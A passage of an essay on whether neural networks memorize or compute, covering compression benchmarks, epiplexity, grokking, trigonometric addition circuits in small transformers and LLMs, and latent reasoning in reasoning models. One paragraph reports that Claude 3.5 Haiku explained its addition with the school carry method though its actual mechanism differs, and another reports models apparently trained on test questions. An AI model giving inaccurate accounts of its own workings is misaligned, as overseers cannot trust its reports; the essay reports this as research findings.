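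The largest Chinchilla model compressed the text to 0.66 bits per byte. Mahoney estimated the limit for English at about one bit per character, and wrote in 2009 that no program had reached it. But Chinchilla's training data included Wikipedia, so some of this performance may come from memorization. Contamination can greatly reduce the loss, because a model that assigns a probability of 0.99 to each token of a memorized passage needs only 145 bits to encode 10,000 tokens.

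Recall is less likely to explain the results for images and speech. Chinchilla had trained mainly on text, and Delétang and colleagues think it unlikely that image or audio files were in the training data as text. The model compressed better as it received more of each piece, which suggests that it was picking up patterns as it went along. The small network more than doubled the size of the images and speech. The comparison is good evidence that the large models can find statistical patterns in unfamiliar data, but not that they understand pictures or speech, since gzip also shrinks these files and does little more than look for repeated strings.

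Counting model size reverses the ranking. At two bytes per parameter, the largest Chinchilla model takes up 140 gigabytes, 140 times the size of the text. Its compressed output is smaller than LZMA2's by 14.7 percent of the original file, so it would have to compress about 950 gigabytes of similar text to make up for its size. *hutter prize*, a page on the writer Gwern Branwen's website, gives a more extreme example. If one model is a terabyte larger than another and saves an extra 0.01 bits per byte, it breaks even only after compressing about 800 terabytes.

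The result depends on how much text the model's size is compared with. An 8-billion-parameter model takes up 16 gigabytes, which is 16 times the size of a one-gigabyte test but only about 0.2 percent of 7 terabytes of training text. Counting a general-purpose model's full size when it compresses a single gigabyte seems too harsh, because most of what it has learned is about other things. But if its size isn't counted at all, the model gets credit for text it has merely stored. Testing it on text written after its training avoids this problem, since it can't have stored that text.

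### Compression and test scores

In *Compression Represents Intelligence Linearly*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) examined whether models that compress text better also score higher on tests. They compared 31 public models on 12 tests of knowledge, coding and mathematics, and measured how well each model compressed recent web pages, code and mathematics papers.

Models divide text into tokens of different lengths, so Huang and colleagues counted bits per character instead of bits per token. *Is Compression Really Linear with Code Intelligence?* (2025) applies this measure to several programming languages and shows that it equals bits per token multiplied by tokens per character. A model whose tokens are twice as long can use twice as many bits on each and still compress equally well.

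Across all areas combined, the correlation between bits per character and average test score was −0.93, where −1 would be a perfect straight line. The fitted line predicted a model's score with a typical error of about 3 percentage points. Huang and colleagues see this as support for the idea that better compression indicates greater intelligence.

The correlation is strong, but it doesn't show whether models learned algorithms or stored answers. Huang and colleagues did not count model size, so facts stored in a model did not add to its measured compressed size. One of the strongest correlations (−0.951) was with TriviaQA, which consists largely of factual questions. Larger models with more training probably improve at both prediction and tests, so the correlation is also weak evidence that compression itself produces competence. The study covered only base models, which have not been further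 trained to answer users' questions.

Compression of fresh text can, however, help reveal contamination. Alibaba's Qwen models did better on mathematics tests than their compression predicted. Huang and colleagues then examined the least probable fifth of the tokens in each test question. A model that assigns high probability even to these tokens was probably trained on the question. By this measure, the Qwen models appeared to have been trained on the training questions from two mathematics tests and the actual test questions from one of them. Huang and colleagues excluded these models from the correlation for mathematics. DeepSeek's coding models also did better than predicted, but showed no such signs. Huang and colleagues suspected that private training data had helped them, but had no reliable way to check.

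The relationship also depends on the type of text. It was much weaker between knowledge scores and compression of code, and between mathematics scores and compression of general web pages. One reason is that a particular skill may affect very few of the bits in a text. Suppose a million characters of web text contain 100 sums, and each answer takes ten bits to encode for a model that can't add. At one bit per character, the answers account for 1,000 of the million bits. The model that can't add would therefore be only 0.001 bits per character worse than one that always adds correctly, a difference that slightly better prediction of punctuation could hide.

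### Facts that follow no rule

Some of the knowledge a competent model needs can't be compressed much. *Does Learning Require Memorization?* (2019), by Vitaly Feldman, argues that a classifier may have to memorize seemingly useless labels to perform nearly as well as possible. Feldman counts a training example's label as memorized if the model predicts it after training, but would be unlikely to do so if trained on the same data without that example.

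The argument depends on the "long tail", the many kinds of cases that are individually rare but common together. Suppose 10,000 rare bird species make up a fifth of a photo collection, with each species accounting for one photo in 50,000. A random training set of 50,000 photos will contain exactly one photo each of about 3,700 of these species, and new photos of those 3,700 will make up about 7 percent of a test. A learner that treats every label it has seen only once as noise will get them all wrong, while a learner that stores the labels can recognize another bird that looks like the stored one.

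Minimum description length does not favor storing such a label. The species appears only once in the training data, so adding its name to the model takes at least as many bits as it saves. Storing the name saves bits overall only if the species appears again. The shortest description of the training data can therefore omit facts that would improve performance on the test.

*Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025), a survey of this research, says it is unclear how far the theoretical results apply to more typical datasets and warns that memorization may do harm when many labels are wrong. *Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition* (2025) extends Feldman's argument, suggesting that memorized rare examples can help a model handle new combinations of their features. If so, a model's general methods are useful partly because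 of the facts it has stored, and it would be a mistake to subtract all of those facts when measuring competence.

### Rules that a learner cannot find

The opposite problem arises when data follow a short rule but look random. Mahoney describes a file of a billion zero bytes, encrypted with the key "foobar". A short program can produce the encrypted file, so the file's Kolmogorov complexity is tiny. Anyone without the key would have to guess it or break the encryption method to compress the file at all.

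A failure to compress therefore shows only that the learner did not find a rule with the time and methods it had; a rule may still exist. The search for intelligent programs could face the same problem. Aaronson mentions the mathematician Gil Kalai's speculation that an efficient program for passing the Turing test might exist but take exponential resources to find.

Finzi and colleagues deal with this problem by limiting the time a program may take. From all the programs that run within a time limit T, they choose the program P* that minimizes

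|P| + E[log₂ 1/P(X)],

where |P| is the length of the program in bits and the second term is the average length of the data X when encoded with its help. This is a two-part code with a time limit. They call the length of P* the *epiplexity* of the data, and the remaining cost of encoding the data its *time-bounded entropy*. Epiplexity is meant to measure the structure that a learner with limited time can extract, while time-bounded entropy measures what still looks random to it.

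A million tosses of a fair coin have high entropy and almost no epiplexity, because a very short program can assign every sequence the same probability. An alternating series of zeros and ones is low in both. Finzi and colleagues prove that the output of a secure pseudorandom generator also has high entropy and almost no epiplexity for any learner limited to polynomial time, even though a short program produced it. The proof assumes that such generators exist, as cryptographers generally believe.

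They also tested the idea on cellular automata. An automaton here is a row of 64 cells, each black or white, in which a fixed rule updates every cell according to its own color and those of its two neighbors. There are only 256 such rules, so any of them takes 8 bits to specify. Finzi and colleagues trained language models to predict the row after 48 updates:

| Rule | What happened in training | Time-bounded entropy | Epiplexity |
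|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | The model soon predicted the row well | Low | Low |
| 30 | The model made no progress | High | Low |
| 54 | The model kept improving with more computation | Medium | High |

For rule 54, a model with too little computation to follow every update could still learn about recurring shapes and what happens when they collide. Describing these shapes and collisions takes a longer program than the rule does. When Finzi and colleagues gave enough computation to a model that could work through the updates one at a time, the epiplexity suddenly fell, probably because the model had learned the short rule. A learner with limited time may need a longer program than a learner with plenty of time, so the shortest program is not always the best.

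In an experiment with chess, models that compressed their initial training data less well learned more that was useful elsewhere, which is a further reason not to judge learning by loss alone. Finzi and colleagues trained models on records of games in two formats. One gave the moves and then the final position, which the model could work out by following the moves. The other gave the final position first, and the model had to predict the moves that led to it. The second format was harder to predict but had higher epiplexity. After further training, models that had started with it did equally well on chess puzzles and much better at judging which side was ahead.

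Most of the information in ordinary data is noise by this measure. In a collection of small images, over 99 percent of the information was random detail, such as the exact values of pixels. Finzi and colleagues compared web text, chess games and images at this scale, and found that web text had the highest epiplexity. They suggest that this helps explain why training on text improves performance on a wide range of tasks.

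They also warn that epiplexity is "not a guarantee" of success on any particular unfamiliar task, because the structure a model has learned may be irrelevant to that task. *Compositional Objectives* (Vivekananda, Bettadapura and Subramanian, 2026) proves a similar point about an approximation to epiplexity that researchers can use in training. Two sets of internal features can get the same score even if one allows perfect classification and the other is no better than chance.

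Epiplexity also does not separate algorithms from lookup tables. Suppose a dataset consists of random entries from a telephone directory, repeated many times. The best program will store the directory, because storing each entry saves bits whenever it recurs. The directory then counts as structure and adds to the epiplexity, although no rule connects the names with the numbers.

### Compression and understanding

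Some authors go further and connect compression with understanding. *The Information-theoretic and Algorithmic Approach to Human, Animal and Artificial Cognition* (2015) quotes the mathematician Gregory Chaitin's remark that "compression is comprehension". It proposes that compression is a necessary condition for minds and consciousness, but "clearly not a ...".

*A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems*, by the philosopher David Freeborn (2026), makes the same distinction in more detail. Freeborn says that a system understands a property of something if it meets four conditions. The system must contain an adequate internal model of the thing, and the model must track the property without memorizing it. The parts of the model must be suitably connected to the parts of the thing, and the system must be able to use the model to work out facts about the property, at least approximately.

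Freeborn illustrates degrees of understanding with the history of astronomy. Tycho Brahe recorded the planets' positions and could predict them a short time ahead by interpolation. Johannes Kepler could derive the positions from ellipses and a few laws, and Isaac Newton could explain the ellipses with a law of gravity. Each step replaced many separate facts with a more general principle. Freeborn places a system that memorizes at the other extreme and, like Choi, recognizes it by the fact that its description has to grow with the number of cases it covers.

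On this account, compression is necessary because a system that only lists its data has no model to reason from. It is not sufficient because a system can compress the wrong thing, which Freeborn describes as compressing "noise rather than signal". For example, an image classifier might identify cows by the grass behind them. This shortcut is brief and works well when the photos show cows in fields, but it fails when a cow is on a beach.

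Calling the grass noise is a little misleading, since it predicts the label in those photos and it is correct to use it in the two-part code. Whether it is noise depends on which other photos the classifier is supposed to handle. Description length measured on the original photos can't determine this, because a rule about grass may be just as short as a rule about cows and fit those photos just as well.

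## What is found inside networks that learned arithmetic

Storage and compression give only indirect evidence of how a network gets its answers. With small arithmetic problems, researchers can check that evidence by working out the network's mechanism. Many use modular arithmetic, in which numbers wrap around like the hours on a clock, so 9 + 5 = 2 modulo 12. Addition modulo a number p has only p² possible sums, so researchers can train a network on some and test it on all the others.

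### Generalization long after memorization

Power, Burda and colleagues (2022), in *Grokking*, trained small transformers, the type of network behind most language models, to fill in tables for operations such as addition and division modulo 97. Each number was represented by an arbitrary symbol, so a network could learn how the numbers were related only from the equations. In one run, a network trained on half of the division table got nearly all of that half right within 1,000 training steps. On the other half, it did little better than guessing until about step 100,000, and it took nearly a million steps to get almost everything right. Power and colleagues called this delayed generalization grokking.

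The half of the table that the network was trained on takes about 31,000 bits to store. Even at 0.8 bits per parameter, the network's 400,000 parameters could have held the whole table five times over, so its size does not show that it found a general method. But the network never saw the other half of the table, so it could not have memorized those answers.

When networks trained on more equations, their accuracy on seen and unseen equations rose almost together. As the number of training equations fell, the delay between the two grew quickly. On a table showing how rearrangements of five objects combine, networks that saw 25 to 30 percent of the entries took 40 to 50 percent longer to generalize for each percentage point of data removed.

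For the operation x³ + xy² + y modulo 97, the networks memorized their training equations but never generalized in the time allowed, even after seeing 95 percent of the table. The rule fits on one line, but as with Mahoney's encrypted file, its shortness didn't help the networks because they didn't find it.

### Addition by rotation

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, worked out what one such network had learned. It was a transformer with a single layer, trained on 30 percent of the 12,769 sums modulo 113. It soon fitted the training sums, and after about 10,000 epochs, or passes through the training data, it got nearly all the others right too. Nanda and colleagues found that it adds by rotation:

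1. The network places each number on five dials. On the dial with frequency k, the number a sits at the angle wa, where w = 2πk/113, and the network represents this position by cos(wa) and sin(wa). The five frequencies are 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52.
2. It combines the positions of a and b to get the position of their sum, using the identities cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb) and sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa)cos(wb) + cos(wa)sin(wb).
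3. For every possible answer c, it calculates cos(w(a + b − c)), which equals 1 when c is correct.
4. It adds up the results from the five dials, and the answer with the highest total wins.

Reducing the sum modulo 113 takes no separate step. For example, 100 + 50 is 150, which has the same position on every dial as 37, the correct answer.

One dial would not be enough, because some wrong answer always lands very close to the right one. On the dial with frequency 14, an answer that is 8 too high scores 0.998, and the correct answer scores 1. If all five dials count equally, the correct answer totals 5, the answer that is 8 too high totals only about 1.4, and an answer that is 1 too high totals about −2.

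The network's parameters and activity fit this account closely. Its representation of the input numbers has substantial components at only six of the 56 possible frequencies, and the later parts of the network use five of those. The network has 512 neurons, which are units that each output a single number, and 433 of them closely follow a simple formula in the sines and cosines of one frequency.

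Altering the network gives better evidence. When Nanda and colleagues removed any one of the five frequencies from the network's outputs, the loss rose sharply. When they removed everything except those frequencies, the loss fell by 70 percent. When they removed the ten components of the neurons' activity that carry the five sines and five cosines, the network did worse than random guessing.

The procedure still depends on stored values. The network needs a sine and a cosine for each of 113 numbers on each of five dials, or 1,130 values, compared with 12,769 entries in the full table. With the same number of dials, the number of stored values would grow in proportion to p, while the table grows with p². The network also has no symbol for a number above 112, so it runs a general procedure on a limited domain, as a fixed-width adder does.

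Nanda and colleagues then traced how the procedure developed by measuring, at each stage of training, how well the network did with only the five frequencies and how well it did on its training sums without them. Up to about epoch 1,400, the network memorized the training sums and did not use the five frequencies. From then until epoch 9,400, it relied on them increasingly, but its accuracy on unseen sums stayed poor. That accuracy jumped only in the last phase, up to epoch 14,000, as the network lost its memorized answers. A network can therefore score poorly on held-out questions even when its general method is nearly complete.

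### Why the general method wins

Nanda and colleagues attributed the change partly to weight decay, a common training rule that penalizes large parameters. Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023) developed this idea into a theory in *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency*. A circuit is a mechanism inside a network that turns inputs into scores for the possible answers. Varma and colleagues call a circuit efficient if it produces high scores for the right answers with small parameters, regardless of how much storage it needs or how fast it runs. They measure parameter size by the norm P, the square root of the sum of the squared parameters.

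Training minimizes

training error + αP²/2,

where α sets the strength of the weight decay. The training error keeps falling as the scores of the right answers rise, even after the network gets every answer right. Training therefore pushes the scores up, while weight decay makes large parameters costly. Suppose a memorizing circuit needs a norm of 10 to reach a certain score and a general circuit needs only 5. The penalties are 50α and 12.5α, so the network can lower its total loss by shifting from the first circuit to the second. Grokking happens if the network also learns the general circuit more slowly.

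The memorizing circuit needs larger parameters to store each new training example, while the general circuit already gives the right answer and needs no change. Varma and colleagues inferred that memorizing requires smaller parameters than the general method below a critical amount of data, and larger ones above it. The two-part code had a similar crossover between a list of answers and the carrying rule.

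Varma and colleagues tested four predictions on addition modulo 113. To measure how large a network's parameters must be to memorize, they trained networks on random answers. As the data grew, these networks needed larger parameters to reach the same scores, while networks that used the trigonometric method did not. Next they continued training networks that could already add perfectly, but on only part of the data. When that part was below a certain size, accuracy on the other sums fell from 100 percent to nearly zero, which they called ungrokking. As they had predicted, the strength of the weight decay did not affect the result.

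Ungrokking is impressive evidence for the theory, because the networks lost a perfect general method without seeing any new examples. The fourth result is weaker evidence. Near the critical amount of data, at least 6 of 200 networks settled at middling accuracy after a delay, but the theory is also compatible with every network ending up with one circuit or the other.

The theory doesn't cover every case. Power and colleagues used no weight decay in the experiments that showed how long generalization can be delayed. Varma and colleagues accept that their explanation is incomplete, and suggest that some other feature of training also favors small parameters. They also assume that a task has one family of general circuits that is learned slowly and one family of memorizing circuits that is learned quickly, with nothing in between. They don't expect this assumption to hold for ordinary language.

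Grokking also does not always mean that a network has discovered an algorithm. In *Omnigrok*, Liu, Michaud and Tegmark (2022) produced grokking on image, language and molecule tasks, and eliminated it on algorithmic tasks. In *Grokking Beyond Neural Networks*, Miller, O'Neill and Bui (2023) found it even in linear regression, which fits a straight line or its equivalent in more dimensions.

### Room to memorize

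Song and Ye tested whether networks grok as soon as they have enough room to memorize their training data. They trained two-layer transformers of many sizes on half of each table of division modulo a prime p. For p = 113, that half contains 6,328 equations. Song and Ye counted about 6.8 bits per answer, for a total of about 43,000 bits. They had measured a capacity of about 0.785 bits per parameter on random answers, so a network needs about 55,000 parameters to memorize the training half.

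The smallest networks did badly on both the training equations and the held-out ones. Somewhat larger networks learned both with no delay between them, and still larger ones memorized first and generalized later. For several primes, the smallest networks that learned the task had slightly fewer parameters than memorizing would have required. More surprisingly, networks with clearly more parameters than memorizing required still generalized without delay.

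Song and Ye explain this as a race between two timescales. The generalization time is the number of epochs a network takes to reach 99 percent accuracy on held-out equations. The memorization time is the number it takes to fit 99 percent of a set of random answers containing the same amount of information. They fitted a formula to each, where P now stands for the number of parameters and f for the share of the network's capacity that memorizing would take up:

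generalization time ≈ 8.02 × 10⁸ · p^(−0.452) · P^(−1.11)

memorization time ≈ 2.94 · e^(15.5f)

For p = 113, the formulas give these values:

| Parameters | Capacity needed to memorize | Epochs to memorize | Epochs to generalize |
|---|---|---|---|
| 120,000 | 46% | 3,700 | 220 |
| 240,000 | 23% | 100 | 100 |
| 1,000,000 | 5.5% | 7 | 21 |
| 10,000,000 | 0.6% | 3 | 2 |

A network with 120,000 parameters has twice the capacity it needs to memorize the training equations, but memorizing them would take about 17 times as long as learning the general method. Spare capacity is therefore poor evidence of memorization. In a network with a million parameters, memorizing is faster, so the network learns the general method late.

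Across ten primes, the size at which the two times were equal closely tracked the size at which grokking began in all ten runs (rank correlation 0.988). Grokking typically began at a size about a third smaller than the crossing point, which for p = 113 means roughly 160,000 parameters. The offset varied with the training settings, so the formulas need refitting for each setting. The generalization time may also include some memorizing, because Song and Ye measured it during ordinary training.

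The last row of the table shows generalization coming first again, so the formulas predict grokking only in a range of middling sizes. This range narrows as p increases, because there is more to memorize, and disappears at about p = 168 (with a 95 percent interval from 149 to 193). Song and Ye then trained networks on larger primes and found five cases of consistent grokking beyond 168, at p = 173, 181 and 191. At 193, 197 and 199, no network size they tried showed a delay in all ten runs. The formulas therefore predicted the trend correctly but not the exact boundary. Runs without a delay still learned the task, since they generalized immediately.

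### Rules of thumb in language models

Language models learn arithmetic from ordinary text. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) tested four models, including Llama3-8B and GPT-J, on problems such as 226 − 68. To find which parts of a model affect its answer, they used activation patching, which replaces part of the model's internal activity with activity from a different problem and checks whether the answer changes.

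In one study, about 200 neurons in each of the middle and later layers were enough to produce most of the correct answers. Many of these neurons respond to a simple numerical pattern. One is active when the result of a subtraction is between 150 and 180, and it raises the scores of all answers in that range. Others respond to different patterns, such as the first number being even. Each neuron makes the right answer only slightly more likely, but together they usually give it the highest score.

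Nikankin and colleagues sorted 91 percent of the important neurons into such types. When they switched off all the neurons of one type, accuracy on the problems that fitted its pattern fell by an average of 29 percentage points, from about 95 percent, and by less on other problems. They concluded that the models use a "bag of heuristics" rather than a robust algorithm or memorized answers. These heuristics usually narrow down the answer without giving it. Nikankin and colleagues acknowledge that they chose categories people can recognize, which may not be the ones the model uses.

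Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, studied similar models and reached a different conclusion. On every sum of two numbers from 0 to 99, GPT-J got 80.5 percent right, Pythia-6.9B got 77.2 percent and Llama3.1-8B got 98.0 percent. All three represent a number by its position on circles with periods of 2, 5, 10 and 100 and on a straight line that tracks its size, which together form a kind of helix. The circle of period 10 gives the last digit, and the circle of period 2 separates odd from even.

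Kantamneni and Tegmark argue that the models add by rotating these circles, much as Nanda's small network does. In GPT-J, attention heads, which move information between words, first bring the two numbers together. Layers 14 to 18 then build the position of the sum, and layers 19 to 27 turn it into an answer. To test this, the researchers replaced the model's activity with values calculated from the helix, which restored much of its ability to answer correctly. But they could not find the step that combines two positions into one. They suspect, but have not shown, that the model uses the trigonometric identities.

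The two accounts overlap. A neuron that responds to even numbers implements a heuristic in one account and reads the circle of period 2 in the other. *Pre-trained Large Language Models Use Fourier Features to Compute Addition* similarly describes features with long periods that estimate the size of the answer and features with short periods that determine properties such as whether it is even. Nikankin and colleagues accept that such features exist but consider them only part of a larger collection. Whether the parts form one coordinated procedure is still disputed.

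### How a model adds 36 and 59

In March 2025, researchers at Anthropic described in the Transformer Circuits Thread, an online research publication, how the model Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. One pathway estimates that the sum is near 92. Another looks up the last digits, 6 and 9, in what amounts to a small table, which gives a sum ending in 5. The model combines the two results to get 95.

When the researchers asked the model how it had found the answer, its reply described adding 6 and 9, carrying the 1 and then adding the tens. This is the method taught in school, which the model had presumably learned to describe from its training text, so the explanation is not evidence of how it adds.

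The same table entry is also active in text that doesn't look like arithmetic. For volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, the model predicts 1995 because it adds 36 to 1959, the year before the journal's first volume. When the researchers replaced the entry for 6 and 9 with the one for 9 and 9, the model predicted 1998. The model thus uses one stored fact for both sums and citations, while a table of whole answers would need a separate entry for each case.

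Combining an estimate of a sum with the sum's last digit can give the exact answer. If the estimate is always within 4 of the true sum, the answer is the nearest number with the right last digit. If the estimate is off by more than 5, the answer is wrong by a multiple of ten. The method therefore works well for two-digit numbers, but for hundred-digit numbers, getting an estimate within a few units of the true sum would require doing most of the addition.

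### One adding mechanism for several tasks

In *Arithmetic in the Wild*, Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) found a more direct case of reuse. They asked Llama-3.1-8B questions such as which month comes six months after August. The model converts August to 8, adds 6 to get 14, and then converts 14 to February. It does this even though it represents the months in a circle and could have found the answer by moving around that circle.

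*A Geometric Calculator Inside a Neural Network*, a summary from Goodfire, where several of the researchers work, explains that the model adds by solving several small problems at once. For example, the sum 6 + 8 leaves a remainder of 0 when divided by 2, 4 when divided by 5 and 4 when divided by 10. Together with results on larger circles, these remainders identify 14.

Most of this computation depends on 28 neurons in layer 18, about 0.2 percent of the layer's neurons. When Feucht and colleagues switched them off, accuracy on ordinary addition fell from 95 to 24 percent. Switching off all the other neurons in the layer instead lowered it only to 86 percent. The neurons form groups, one for each period, and the outputs of a group combine to point to the right place on its circle. Switching off the two neurons of period 2 made the model more likely to choose a number next to the right one.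 This coordination favors Kantamneni and Tegmark's account over the view that the model uses an unordered collection of rules.

The model uses the same neurons for numbers, months, weekdays and hours. Feucht and colleagues also copied the model's internal activity from a question about months into an ordinary sum, and the model often answered with the number it had calculated for the months. Goodfire suggests that having a limited number of parameters encourages this reuse, which is the efficiency argument applied to training. The experiments establish the reuse but don't test this explanation.

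The researchers could control the answers by moving the model's position on the circles only when they made the circles ten times their natural size, so other parts of the model probably matter too. They also studied only one model and did not work out how it converts 14 to February. *Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal* (2026) reports that further training sharpened the existing circles in layer 18 of the same model.

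### Separating memorization by curvature

Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025), in *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*, looked for memorization without first identifying a mechanism. They measured curvature, which is how sharply a model's loss rises when its parameters change slightly in a particular direction. The loss on a single memorized passage may rise sharply in a direction that barely affects other passages, so the curvature in that direction is low when averaged over a large sample of text. Directions that the model uses for most text keep a moderate curvature.

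They estimated these averages for OLMo-2 7B from about 20 million tokens and removed the flattest directions from some of its layers. The edited model reproduced far less of its training text. It could still reason logically and answer questions about facts given in the prompt, but it got worse at recalling facts and at arithmetic.

Merullo and colleagues suggest that arithmetic relies on specialized directions, whether or not the model has memorized particular sums. Little ordinary text involves adding numbers, so even a perfect adding mechanism would have almost no effect on the average loss. A group of neurons like the 28 in Llama could therefore show low curvature, although it stores no complete sums. Curvature seems to separate widely used mechanisms from rarely used ones, and the rarely used ones include more than memorized passages.

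### Between a table and an algorithm

These networks all combine features of a table and an algorithm. Nanda's network runs a general procedure on stored sines and cosines. Claude 3.5 Haiku uses a table of single digits, as a child does, but estimates instead of carrying. During grokking, a network can contain a memorizing circuit and a general one at the same time.

Whether a set of rules is a heuristic or an algorithm also depends on the domain. Rules about size and last digits can give the right answer to every two-digit sum, which makes them an algorithm for those sums, but fail on longer ones. Conversely, the rotation method in GPT-J is exact in theory, but the model gets almost a fifth of two-digit sums wrong.

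The more useful questions are therefore how much a mechanism stores, how that amount grows with the domain, and which inputs it fails on. The parts of Claude and Llama that researchers have traced use the same entry or neuron for many answers, unlike a table of complete answers. This confirms for a few real models what could only be inferred from their size in the storage argument.

A mechanism found in one network is weak evidence about another, even on the same problems, because a task can have several solutions. Some networks learn modular addition by a different method, nicknamed the Pizza algorithm, and *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) notes that changing the training settings can change which mechanism a network learns.

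Nikankin and colleagues used only problems that the models had answered correctly when looking for their circuits, and Kantamneni and Tegmark did the same in their patching tests. This makes the mechanism easier to see but may give too favorable a picture of it. Both studies also used only numbers short enough for the model to read as a single token. Models that read longer numbers in pieces need a further method to combine the pieces.

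A network can also get the answer wrong despite a sound mechanism. Llama-3.1-8B tends to fail on questions such as "twenty months after October". Feucht and colleagues transferred the model's internal activity from such questions to an ordinary sum. They found that in 63 percent of these tests the model had correctly calculated the total (30 in the October example) but then failed to convert it into a month.

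## What the time taken to answer shows

Researchers can rarely trace the mechanism inside a large model, but anyone can time its answers. People draw opposite conclusions from speed. Some hold that a system that takes far too long is not intelligent, however good its answers are. Others suspect that a system that answers a hard question immediately is recalling the answer, since looking up a stored sum can be faster than calculating it.

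### Dennett's demand for speed

In *Fast Thinking*, Dennett (1987) argues in reply to Searle that speed matters. He imagines two machines that run the same program, one about a million times slower because it is made of beer cans tied together with string. A reply that takes the fast machine two seconds would take the slow one about 23 days. Both compute the same function, but only the fast one could guide a body through the real world. Dennett thinks we may therefore call the fast machine a mind but not the slow one.

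The speed Dennett requires is relative to the surroundings. If the events that mattered to us happened a hundred times more slowly, we could think a hundred times more slowly without any loss. Dennett also considers a brain in a two-dimensional world, where nerve fibers can't cross. Signals could take turns at the junctions, like cars at traffic lights, so the brain could in principle be as interconnected as ours, but it would be too slow to produce normal human behavior in our world. He speculates that only organic brains may be fast enough for that, because molecules inside each neuron might do computing that no chip could simulate in time. He admits that this argument is inconclusive at best.

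The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument* reports the philosopher Tim Maudlin's reply that extreme slowness does not rule out thinking or consciousness. The entry adds that meeting aliens who think a thousand times faster than we do would not show that we fail to understand our own languages. The psychologist Steven Pinker thinks slowness misleads our intuitions. Light is an electromagnetic wave, but a magnet waved by hand moves too slowly to produce visible light, and the slowness of Searle's room may likewise hide understanding.

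Dennett seems right about competence, because a deadline can be part of the task. A program that takes an hour to decide whether a car should brake is not competent at driving. Maudlin has the better case about understanding, at least if understanding depends on internal organization, because the slow machine goes through the same steps as the fast one.

Requiring fast answers rules out short programs that find the right answer by trying every possibility, but not lookup tables, which answer quickly if they can exist.

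### Charging for storage and time

Levesque's ways of adding showed that a larger table can save steps. The computer scientist Leonid Levin put storage and time on a single scale. His measure, which *Theory and Applications of Probabilistic Kolmogorov Complexity* (2022) defines formally, is

Kt(x) = min (|p| + log₂ t),

where the minimum covers every program p that prints the string x within t steps, and |p| is the program's length in bits. Doubling the running time costs as much as adding one bit to the program.

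The logarithm comes from a method for finding programs, which *Algorithmic Information Theory* explains. The method runs all programs side by side and gives a program of l bits a 2⁻ˡ share of the time. A 10-bit program that needs 1,000 steps therefore finishes after about 2¹⁰ × 1,000 steps in total. The logarithm of this total, roughly a million, is about 20, with 10 from the program's length and 10 from its running time. Kt is the logarithm of the time this search takes. Unlike Kolmogorov complexity, Kt is computable, although the search is far too slow to use in its plain form.

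We can apply the measure to the complete addition table for ten-digit numbers. Any program that prints the table must write 3.4 × 10²¹ bits, and the time this takes adds about 72 to its score. A program that contains the whole table therefore scores 3.4 × 10²¹ plus 72. A 3,000-bit program that works out each sum by carrying might take a thousand times as many steps, but that adds only 10 more, so its total of about 3,082 is still far lower.

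Levin's measure also penalizes slow programs very little. Suppose a 10,000-bit chess program examines each of the roughly 10¹²⁰ possible games (a common estimate) to the end. Its running time adds only about 400 bits, although the program would never finish its first move. Finzi and colleagues define epiplexity with a hard time limit, which is closer to what Dennett wants.

### Fixed work for each token

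Language models complicate any argument from speed because a transformer does a limited amount of computation for each token. The token passes through a fixed series of layers, and the last layer gives the probabilities for the next token. The model in DeepSeek's *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) has 40 layers and uses 16 billion parameters for each token it generates, or about 32 billion operations at one multiplication and one addition per parameter. Increasing the context from about 4,000 tokens to a million raises the computation per token by only a quarter.

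The model therefore does about as much work on the token after "2 + 2 =" as on the token after a difficult equation. If the answer is a single token, the time it takes is almost no evidence of whether the model recalled it or worked it out.

The number of layers also limits how many steps a model can take in sequence before it answers. If each of 1,000 boxes contains the number of the next box to open, and each layer can follow one link, a model with 40 layers can follow only 40 links. Writing down each box number removes this limit, because every new token becomes part of the input and goes through all the layers again. Writing 1,000 tokens therefore allows 40,000 layers of work in sequence.

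Some chains have shortcuts, however. Each layer could join neighboring links into links twice as long, so ten layers would cover all 1,000 boxes. So even if a problem has many steps, a model might have solved it in one pass.

A model can do more layers of computation without storing more parameters. *Think Twice* (Vollmer, 2026) describes two small models that send every token through the same layers twice. The larger one stores 20 layers, so each token goes through 40 layers of computation.

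### Answers without written reasoning

In *Large Reasoning Models Are (Not Yet) Multilingual Latent Reasoners* (January 2026), Liu, Zhao and colleagues tested how much reasoning a model needs to write out. They used three models with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters, all trained to imitate the reasoning of DeepSeek-R1. The questions were 250 school mathematics problems from the MGSM test and much harder problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition. Each question appeared in 11 languages.

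A model first wrote out its full reasoning, called a trace. The researchers then cut the trace short and made the model give a number immediately. They repeated this at every tenth of the trace for MGSM and every twentieth for AIME. With no trace, models got about 20 percent of the MGSM problems right on the first attempt in English, French and Chinese. On AIME, models gave almost no correct answers early in the trace.

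A model might also be right because the trace had already given the answer. To allow for this, Liu and colleagues calculated

latent reasoning score = ∫ a(r)(1 − g(r)) dr,

where r runs from 0 to 1 and is the share of the trace that the model could see. The model's accuracy at that point is a(r), and g(r) is the share of its correct answers that the visible trace already contained. The results for the largest model were:

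| Test | Average accuracy across cuts | Average share of correct answers already visible | Latent reasoning score |
|---|---|---|---|
| MGSM, English | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.53 |
| MGSM, Swahili | 0.38 | 0.20 | 0.30 |
| AIME, English | 0.18 | 0.61 | 0.06 |

Liu and colleagues conclude that written reasoning mainly brings out an answer the model has already computed. That seems too strong, because about 80 percent of first attempts at MGSM failed when the model wrote no reasoning. Partial reasoning can also include every step except the last addition, so a correct answer given halfway through may depend heavily on what the model has already written. Correct answers given with no written reasoning are much better evidence that the model doesn't need it.

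Those answers could still come from memory. To check, the researchers changed one number in each MGSM question that a model had answered correctly without a trace in at least one of ten attempts. The change was meant to make the old answer wrong. The largest model still gave the old English answer for 32 percent of the questions, and for 20 percent when it could write a new trace. These figures overstate memorization, since the old answer was still correct for about a tenth of the edited questions.

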